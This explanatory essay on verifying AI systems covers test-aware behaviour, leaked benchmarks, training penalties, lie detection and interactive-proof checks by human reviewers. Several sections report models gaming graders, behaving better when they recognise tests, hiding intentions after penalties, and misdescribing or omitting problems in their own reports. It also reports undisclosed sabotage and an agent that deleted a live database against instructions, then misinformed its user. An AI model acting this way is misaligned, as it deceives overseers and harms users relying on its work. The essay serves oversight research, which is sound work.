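A model sometimes behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of attempts that took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative.

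OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models, working as coding agents, heeded a warning they came across in their work, both in a staged test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the staged test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

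The models had often misjudged what the test was for. Security testers often plant false instructions in files to see whether an agent obeys them, and an agent that mistakes a warning for one of these will ignore it. In runs where the model's reasoning named the right purpose, it heeded the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

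peralice's result fits this better than it first appears to, since the added line also told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured.

A staged test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the share of tests it recognises doesn't show which. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes that share for Mythos 5.2 but says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. The earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, does give some evidence. Researchers suppressed one of the model's internal signals associated with tests, and the model misbehaved moderately more often. This suggests that recognition had been hiding some faults, although tampering with a model's internals may have other effects as well. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, also examined the model and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned tests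 so often that Apollo did not think its results were much evidence about alignment either way.

Even a biased test may rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. A buyer could use such a ranking to choose between two models, but she couldn't learn from it how often either one ignores a warning.

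### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, combined a random draw with a staged test. They picked users' messages at random in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything that came after them, and had another model write the next reply. Because the requests were real, little gave the test away, and the models showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use.

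For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at what the model did after release. This is a commitment by the verifier, and it stops her from adjusting a forecast to suit the result. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates were only about as good overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

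In their least accurate forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 instances of calculator hacking, a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Even at the higher rate, an auditor would have to randomly sample about 8,500 finished replies for a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

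Outsiders can try this without a company's private records. OpenAI also had five of its models reply to about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were weaker but still informative.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. When a new model tries to open a file that the old one never opened, another program has to invent the contents, and an inconsistency in them can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI expects each generation of models to detect flaws that the previous one missed.

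### Secret questions and leaked ones

A test of ability has a different weakness, because a model that has seen the questions can repeat the answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, including published tests. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, and a quarter of the problems have leaked. If it gets every leaked problem right and 60% of the rest, it will score 70%.

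Examiners therefore keep some test sets secret, or write new questions and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. For the 2024 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little difference.

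A secret set of test questions becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody leaks it. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each able to solve 70% of problems, and sees their scores on the same hundred secret questions, the best version will score about 78% on average by luck alone. The developer will want to release that version. An examiner can avoid this problem by drawing new questions at random from a large bank for every test, or by writing them after the developer has finished training. The second method makes the model a commitment, because it was fixed before the questions existed.

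Models that can search the internet may find leaked answers during the test itself. Anthropic found such unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. After improving its detection, the company found three more in the best result for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent, marked them wrong, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found eleven in a version with several agents working together. When Anthropic reran those questions without the leaks, the agents still got eight right, so that score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

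Keeping the questions secret stops a model from knowing the answers in advance, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. If the model is trying to do well, this recognition matters less in a test of arithmetic than in a test of obedience. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, warns that a model could deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills.

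### A model pays no fine

Developers can penalise a model's faults in training, even though it has no money to lose. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

A model that has failed at a task can admit this and score 0, or claim success and score 1 if the grader accepts the claim and −*F* if the grader doesn't. If the grader catches 20% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.8 − 0.2*F* on average. Training then favours false claims unless *F* is more than 4, the threshold Becker's formula (1 − *p*)/*p* gives for *p* = 0.2. The formula applies here even though no one fears the penalty. A developer can also set *F* as high as she likes, whereas a trader can't pay a fine larger than his wealth.

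The probability of detection varies between tasks. If the grader catches every false claim in tasks that look like tests and none in other tasks, the highest average score goes to a model that is honest in the first kind and dishonest in the second. A penalty can also lead models to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for bad intentions written in their reasoning, they stopped writing the intentions down but continued most of the misbehaviour.

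No developer can grade every situation, so a great deal depends on how far what a model learns in graded situations carries over to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes mixed evidence. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Good habits might spread as widely. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that showed no sign of being graded. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers presented the request as a graded exercise.

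A model can learn one way of behaving for graded work and another for everything else. A model that behaved well under grading and carelessly elsewhere would do well in every staged test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied reasoning about graders and tests in OpenAI's o3 model. This reasoning had appeared while the model was learning to solve problems, before any safety training. Ordinary training may therefore teach models to notice graders without anyone intending it.

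Penalties seem most likely to produce general honesty when graded cases look exactly like ungraded ones, because the model then has no cue for limiting its honesty to graded cases. The grader also has to check for the fault directly, for instance by running the code instead of reading the model's account of it. Both conditions follow from how training works, but nobody has shown that they are enough to produce general honesty.

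### Mistakes that nobody meant to make

Many errors have nothing to do with motives. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The threat of a spot-check would not fix these errors, just as it would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth.

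Scoring rules can prevent some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This works only if something in the model can distinguish unreliable answers from reliable ones, and an error that appears in thousands of textbooks will look reliable.

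Training has one advantage over a fine here. A developer who knows the right answer can train the model on it, whereas an employer who doesn't know that a certain dust is harmful won't learn it from a fine. The developer can't correct the model this way on questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Asking the same thing again

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), an early use of repetition, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers vary widely in meaning, the model is probably making them up. They measured this variation by entropy, which for ten answers runs from 0 if all agree to about 3.3 bits if all differ. They noted that the method doesn't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

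Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, makes up a different answer each time for 5%, and gives the same wrong answer every time for the other 5%. If ten fresh copies agree, that rules out the made-up answers, but the chance that the shared answer is wrong is still 5 in 95, or about 5.3%, and it would be the same if a thousand copies agreed.

Asking a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Independent guessers choosing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

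Copies of an AI system are easier to keep apart than human suspects, as long as they don't share files or a memory. But separation helps less here than in two-prover proofs, where the verifier draws new random questions every round and no consistent set of answers can support a false claim. Asking ten copies the same question is more like repeating a test ten times without making a new random choice.

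Follow-up questions are meant to get new information from the model. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked models that had just lied a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple formula could detect the lie from their answers. It even worked on models that the researchers hadn't used to build it. But in *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) collected tens of thousands of lies and honest answers from four models and found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model lied.

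Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it to list any instructions it failed to follow. Training rewards this list only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the score for the original answer. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to admit it in about 4% of cases. The method resembles Azar and Micali's payment rule because both give the highest reward for a truthful answer. However, it depends on the grader's ability to recognise an honest list, and a model can't list a mistake it hasn't detected.

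### Answers that convince the wrong person

A checker who can't assess an answer tends to judge it by how it sounds, and training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval on difficult reading and programming questions, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made people more likely to approve wrong answers but did not make the models better at the tasks.

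Even an experienced tester can come close to accepting a false account. When an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice read the model's explanations and at first suspected the grader was wrong. Anyone relying on the explanations alone would have cleared the model, but a closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had misdescribed its own work, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code.

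An AI system's final summary of its work may be the least reliable part to sample. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for the GPT-6.2 models that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would continue an act of sabotage. Forkast reports that in 76% of the cases where it did, the model reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

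An auditor does better to pick a claim from the summary at random and compare it with something she can inspect herself, such as the file or the program's output. This is usually possible with code but much harder with a legal strategy or a plan for a drug trial, where she would need a formal protocol to break a long argument into steps small enough for her to judge.

### Harm that comes before the audit

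If an auditor examines a random 1% of an AI agent's actions and recognises every harmful one she examines, the agent will have taken a hundred harmful actions, on average, by the time she finds one. A company can correct a hundred misleading summaries, but it may not be able to recover a hundred deleted databases or stolen passwords.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The data survived because the company could undo the deletion. Inspecting the agent's work afterward could not have restored it.

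It makes sense to check hard-to-reverse actions before they happen. If one action in a thousand is hard to reverse, a person who reviews every one of these has a tenth of the work of an auditor who samples 1% of all actions. But they are hard to identify, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful action. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents of this kind, then began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also turned the failures into staged tests, and reports that models that improved on these tests behaved more safely in real use.

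Some failures are too serious to wait for in finished work. To look for them, OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. However, the tests are staged, so they are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. Randomly sampling real work is no substitute for these tests when the failures are this serious.

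OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Such a result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Three thousand staged tests without a fault would normally show, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 count, and the limit rises to about 1%. If the testers don't know how many it recognised, they can't calculate a limit.

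## When can a person get a guarantee by questioning an AI system?

Someone who questions an AI system about a single fixed claim can sometimes limit her risk of accepting a falsehood, even if the system knows she is checking. For example, if she checks a random entry in a finished schedule and it clashes with another, the system can't remove the clash. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the number of such checks a person needs if she sometimes makes mistakes.

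### Keeping score

The reviewer first fixes the claim and chooses δ, the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting it if it is false. She starts with an evidence value of 1. In each round she asks the AI system for a detail and checks it. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she multiplies the evidence value by

1/(1 − *c*(1 − *q*)).

Here *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly done check, and *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the person does the check correctly. She accepts the claim when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it, which means only that she didn't collect enough evidence.

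A false claim fails whenever she checks correctly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The formula assumes that a false claim passes in all other cases, so its denominator is the highest possible chance that a false claim passes. With *q* = 1/2 and *c* = 0.9, that chance is 55%, and each pass multiplies the evidence value by about 1.82. Five passes bring it to only 19.9, so she needs six to reach 20.

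The evidence value works like the score in the BRAVO ballot audit. If the claim is false and the value is 10, the next check has at most a 55% chance of raising it to 18.2. Otherwise the value drops to zero and the review ends, so the average after the check is at most 10. The value for a false claim therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, and it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

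This argument holds even if the AI system changes tactics after every question. It also holds if the reviewer chooses different kinds of check as she goes, provided she sets each multiplier before asking the question.

The figure for *q* can come from mathematics, but *c* is much harder to justify. It has to hold for every answer the system might give, including a true answer written so confusingly that she misreads it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from other reviewers or other tasks wouldn't be enough.

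### When a longer review is worse

A true claim is accepted only if it passes every check. If, in each round, the AI system gives a usable answer with probability at least *a* and the reviewer checks it correctly with probability at least *c*, a true claim passes *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*. Each extra round lowers this bound as well as the chance of accepting a false claim.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and a true one at least 80% of the time. She has a 98.5% chance of doing the first check correctly and becomes slightly less reliable with each later one. A correct check misses a false claim at most 20% of the time. Any review of two to eleven checks meets both targets. A single check gives too little evidence, and with twelve she can no longer be sure of accepting a true claim at least 80%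 of the time.

The reviewer might prefer to check everything at once. Suppose the AI system returns a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices, and she can either redo the multiplication or run Freivalds' random test five times. Her target error rates are now 5% for accepting a wrong product and 10% for rejecting a right one.

| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
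|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random tests | 6.5% | over 90% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random tests | under 3.3% | under 90% |

Only five tests meet both targets. Redoing the multiplication would be conclusive if she never made a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues assume she gets it right only 93.8% of the time, a figure they derive from a made-up measure of how much each task demands of her. When they halved the assumed demand of the full multiplication, it met both targets too, with figures of 3.4% and 96.6%. The example shows that several small checks can give a better guarantee than one big one, but finding out whether they do for real people would require an experiment.

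### A conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues' main example needs no mathematics from the reviewer. An AI system draws up a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements that the schedule must meet. Each session must suit its speakers and its room, which gives ten requirements. No two sessions may clash over a room or over a speaker, which gives two requirements for each of the 45 pairs, or 90 more.

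She draws one of the 100 requirements at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose she draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check fails whatever the system outputs.

But if only one requirement is broken, a draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, so *q* is 0.99. The table compares this with a test that catches a false claim half the time. It assumes that δ is 5%, that the system always supplies the right entries, and that every slip by the organiser makes a sound requirement look broken.

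| Chance that she checks correctly | Passes needed, *q* = 0.5 | True claim accepted | Passes needed, *q* = 0.99 | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% | 299 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% | 302 | 5% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% | 332 | almost never |

An organiser who is right 90% of the time therefore needs 332 passed checks. If she has time for twenty and they all pass, the evidence value is only 1.2.

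Her own mistakes are a bigger problem than the number of checks, because one mistake is enough to make her reject a good schedule. To accept a true claim at least 80% of the time after about 300 checks, she could make only about one mistake per 1,300 checks. She could look twice before declaring a conflict, but this takes more time, and repeating the checks that pass as well would double the work.

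Random checks are a poor choice here because the list is short and a single fault makes the claim false. If she has at least a 90% chance of noticing a conflict each time she looks at it, she can go through the whole list twice, in 200 checks, and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. She would still have to recheck anything that seemed wrong, to avoid rejecting a good schedule by mistake.

Sampling is more useful if she can live with a few conflicts and fix them on the day. If at least five requirements are broken, each draw finds one at least 5% of the time, and 66 passed checks are enough at 90% reliability. She can conclude that there are fewer than five conflicts, but not that there are none.

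### Room for follow-up questions

A reviewer who asks only random questions can't follow up on anything suspicious. If she asks only follow-up questions, the AI system can influence where she looks. It might explain at length how it solved a difficulty in Room 2, so that she spends her time there and never notices a clash in Room 5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed share of the questions for random checks. Before each question, she draws lots to decide whether it will be random or a follow-up. Every pass counts towards acceptance, but she uses a smaller multiplier that assumes the follow-up questions would never catch anything. If a share λ of her questions are random, and a correct random check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ, the false-pass bound for each question becomes

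*q* = 1 − λρ.

If one-fifth of the questions are random, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332. That is about the same as asking 332 random questions with four unscored follow-ups each. The matrix test, which catches a wrong product at least half the time, requires far fewer extra checks. If half of the questions are random, a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs eleven passes instead of five.

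The follow-up questions may well be the ones that find the fault, and a single failed check is enough to reject the claim. But passing them does not strengthen the guarantee, because nobody can calculate how often they would find a fault if the system were trying to hide one. The safety agency that kept twenty of its hundred visits random made a similar choice, although it had to give up some promising targets.

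### Two models in the roles

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model defends an answer and another questions it, but they haven't tested their protocol on people. Most of the simulations come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. The first model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The second model can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. The first model may change its answer in response, so the researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the first model hadn't changed it.

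The questioning model followed no prescribed checks and kept no evidence value. It chose its own questions and could accept an answer without asking any. The results therefore don't test the guarantee, but they show what happens when a verifier relies on its own judgment of an argument.

The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many more subjects and is harder.

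| Questions | Prover and verifier | False initial answers accepted | True initial answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
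| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, was a useful verifier. Of the 108 answers it accepted, 94% were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, and only 15% of the answers it accepted were right. The answers it didn't accept were right slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. If so, its acceptance was least informative on the questions where a user would most want help.

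A verifier that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones can still accept many wrong ones if most of the answers it checks are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted correct answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). In a second version, the researchers told Sonnet to stay convincing and that its questioner was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted 18 (9%), but the difference could easily be luck. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. This may be because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where Haiku also struggles, though 47 mistakes are too few to be sure. The experiment also tested only two scripted ways of lying,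 so it is weak evidence of what the best possible liar could achieve.

Questioning an AI system may not work better than asking it the same question several times. When Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. In a version where Haiku had to challenge at least once, it accepted 65% of the answers, and 90% of those were right. The two methods made somewhat different mistakes. Of Sonnet's unanimous answers, Haiku didn't accept eight of the twelve wrong ones, but it also didn't accept 27 right ones. On the 107 questions where Sonnet was unanimous and Haiku accepted the answer, 96% of the answers were right.

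A human reviewer could do better or worse than Haiku, but the evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite isn't encouraging. In experiments from 2020, William Saunders and others showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

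Zhang and colleagues propose measuring *c* by comparing three groups. The first would review a whole claim at once, the second would check pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and the third would request the same pieces by asking questions. Comparing the second and third groups would test whether the conversation adds any benefit beyond having small pieces to check.

### More tries, same mistake

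The 5% limit applies to one review of one claim. If a reviewer rejects an answer and the AI system offers another, she has to start again with an evidence value of 1. If the reviews are independent, a system that offers twenty wrong answers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, gets at least one accepted 64% of the time.

She can fix this by dividing the 5% among the attempts. If she allows up to twenty, each may have only a 0.25% chance of false acceptance, so the evidence value has to reach 400 instead of 20. With a test that catches a false claim half the time and a reviewer who never makes a mistake, this takes nine passes instead of five. With the conference schedule, it would take hundreds more passes.

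Sedoc and colleagues discuss restarting their simulated dialogue until the verifier accepts an answer. They recognise that this would mean picking the best of several attempts, which makes acceptance look more reliable than it is. The verifier accepted 75% of the answers in one of their GPQA experiments that allowed up to six attempts, compared with 57% in an experiment with one attempt. About 97% of the accepted answers were right in both cases, but the six-attempt experiment also used a much stronger verifier, so this doesn't show that retrying is harmless.

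A company faces a similar decision when it has one AI system draft a document and another evaluate it repeatedly. Suppose the evaluator approves a sound draft 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, with fresh randomness in every evaluation. The company releases a draft if a large enough share of the evaluations are favourable.

| Evaluations | Unsound drafts released if more than half must approve | Unsound drafts released if at least 75% must approve |
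|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 12% |
| 101 | 98% | 0.1% |

More evaluations help a great deal with the higher threshold but make things worse with the lower one. This is because they measure the evaluator's approval rate more precisely, and that rate is 60%, which is above the lower threshold.

To set the threshold correctly, the company has to know how often the evaluator approves unsound drafts. It can estimate this from drafts that people have already judged, but new drafts may be different. If the evaluator approved 80% of new unsound drafts, even the 75% threshold would let about nine in ten of them through after 101 evaluations. Zhang and colleagues discuss a method by Young Hyun Cho and Will Wei Sun for deciding when a system that writes and revises should release its output. It uses a running evidence value much like the one Zhang and colleagues use, but derives the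 multipliers from evaluators' scores on reference cases, so its guarantee also depends on how closely those cases resemble new ones. A random draw from the list of scheduling requirements doesn't depend on such a resemblance, because its bound comes from the length of the list.

### Claims that rest on human judgement

So far the reviewer has compared entries with records or numbers with numbers, but many tasks people give AI systems have no such records. A legal contract is sound if a competent lawyer would approve every clause, and no formula can settle that. To check a long contract efficiently, a verifier would want to consult the lawyer about only a few clauses.

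The powerful proofs described earlier don't work here. In the dinner party example, the sumcheck verifier could set Ann's attendance to 10 because the rules for the guest list were a formula. If one of the rules had been "the host would enjoy the evening", the verifier would have had to ask the host about a party that Ann attends ten times, which is a meaningless question.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat such a task as a computation that can consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. The oracle may be a person or a large database. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has argued that an interactive proof must work with such oracles to be relevant to AI safety. In one known solution, two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge, but this assumes that the models are equally capable and that one is honest. Chen and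 colleagues wanted a method that needs only one model.

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no such method can work for every computation. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a computation that queries an unpredictable oracle many times and depends on every answer. Suppose a task takes 1,000 human judgements, each a yes or a no, and the result is whether the number of yeses is even. A single false judgement reverses the result. If the judgements are unrelated, the verifier can't detect the false one from the other 999, so she has to ask the person about it directly. If she asks about 100 of the 1,000 at random, she misses it 90% of the time. To make a false result unlikely to pass, she has to ask about nearly all of them.

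Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves to computations they call robust. A computation is robust at level ε if its result stays the same even when someone falsifies a share ε of the oracle's answers. To change the result of a computation robust at the 1% level, a liar has to falsify more than 1% of the answers, and a random sample can find false answers that common.

Their simplest procedure has four steps:

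1. The AI system carries out the whole task and records every question it would put to the person, with the answer it expects.
2. It commits to this record by sending a short fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is the top of a hash tree, which lets the system reveal any entry later and prove that the entry was there from the start.
3. It proves, with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier doesn't have to read the record for this.
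4. The verifier draws 2/ε entries at random, and the system reveals them. She puts those questions to the person and compares the answers.

At the 1% level she asks 200 questions, however long the task is. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 questions miss them is at most 13.5%. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives a looser limit of one-half for the whole procedure, which she can lower by repeating the procedure. The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against any prover, but these require more rounds and more work from the verifier.

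They have another procedure for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the verifier needs to consult the oracle only once. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but somebody the verifier trusts must be able to supply the encoding's value at any point she picks. A person can't do this, for the same reason that the host can't judge ten Anns.

### How robust are real tasks?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. The arithmetic gives this some support. If a lawyer judges each clause correctly 99.9% of the time, she gets all 1,000 clauses of a contract right only about 37% of the time, even if nobody is trying to deceive her.

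An accidental mistake usually affects a clause that hardly matters, but a liar can put the false answer where it does the most harm. A single clause can ruin a contract that is otherwise reliable enough for everyday business.

A count of opinions comes closer to meeting the procedure's requirements because, as in an election audit, a liar can reverse a clear majority only by falsifying many answers. But a majority vote doesn't meet the formal definition, which requires robustness for every input, because some votes are close. An auditor can solve this by asking everyone when the reported margin is too small.

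Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy might make other tasks robust. For example, several people could answer each question and the majority would decide. Suppose fifteen lawyers judge each clause of the 1,000-clause contract. A liar who wants one bad clause approved has to falsify up to eight judgements, but that is only eight out of 15,000. The computation is robust at about the 0.05% level, so the verifier would need nearly 4,300 draws. Adding more lawyers barely helps, because the verifier would still need at least 4,000 draws. This minimum grows in proportion to the length of the contract.

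Majority voting protects each clause separately, but the verifier needs redundancy that links the clauses, so that a lie about one shows up in many places. Polynomials can provide this redundancy for a ledger, but nobody seems to know how to provide it for a lawyer's opinions. Chen and colleagues list a theory of redundancy among their open problems.

Tasks in which one answer determines the next question are especially fragile. If a reviewer first asks whether a contract is a loan or a sale and then uses a different checklist for each, a false first answer can change everything after it. The definition of robustness takes such chains of questions into account, and a task like this would usually not meet it.

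Chen and colleagues haven't tested the procedure on real tasks, and they call for experiments to find out which tasks are robust. Their model also treats the person's judgement as correct by definition and always the same. Zhang and colleagues allow the person to be wrong, but they need a claim that is true or false regardless of her opinion. Neither approach fits a verifier who consults a lawyer about a contract, because the lawyer can be wrong and the question may have no answer independent of legal opinion.

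The verifier must also know which computation the AI system is supposed to carry out, even if she is too slow to do it herself. This may be the hardest condition to meet. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people don't know how to break down into questions.

### Paying for training data

In at least one practical problem, researchers have proved that the estimate they want to check tolerates some false answers. Suppose a company wants to pay people according to how much their data influenced an AI model. It has to estimate how the model would have behaved without particular pieces of data, and the most direct way is to retrain it on many random subsets of the data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small networks to do this for one collection of images. The people being paid can't repeat that training, so they have to trust the company's figures or find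 a way to check them that takes less computation.

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) designed such a check in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*. The company gives each piece of data a score, and the sum of the scores in any subset predicts how a model trained on that subset would behave. An obvious way to check the scores is to train a model on each of several random subsets and measure how far off the predictions are.

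This can miss a simple fraud. The company could calculate the right scores, halve them all and pay out half as much. The predictions would get worse, but a verifier who finds an average squared error of 0.22 can't tell whether that is the lowest possible error or whether the right scores would have given 0.022. She has to compare the company's error with the lowest possible error, without working out the best scores herself.

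A method that Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022 can estimate the lowest possible error in this way. The number of models the verifier has to train to get within ε of it grows as 1/ε³. Karchmer and colleagues cut this to 1/ε² by passing part of the work to the company and spot-checking it, with only one message in each direction. To justify the spot-checks, they had to prove that the estimate still works when some of what the company sends is false, the same kind of tolerance that Chen and colleagues require. Even if the company has unlimited computing power, with high probability the verifier either detects the cheating or still ends up with scores close to the best possible.

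Ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs instead of 1,000, and a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 instead of a million. The number doesn't depend on how many people contributed data. The check is practical for small networks, but training a large language model 10,000 times to verify a payment is not feasible.

The guarantee also protects the scores as a whole better than it protects any one person. If each piece of data has a 50% chance of being in each random subset, the extra error from wrong scores equals the sum of the squares of the individual mistakes. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows one score to be wrong by 0.1. If the model's output lies between −1 and 1 and 50,000 people contributed equally, each person deserves a score of at most about 0.0045. The company could therefore pay a friend more than twenty times what she is owed and stay within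 the tolerance.

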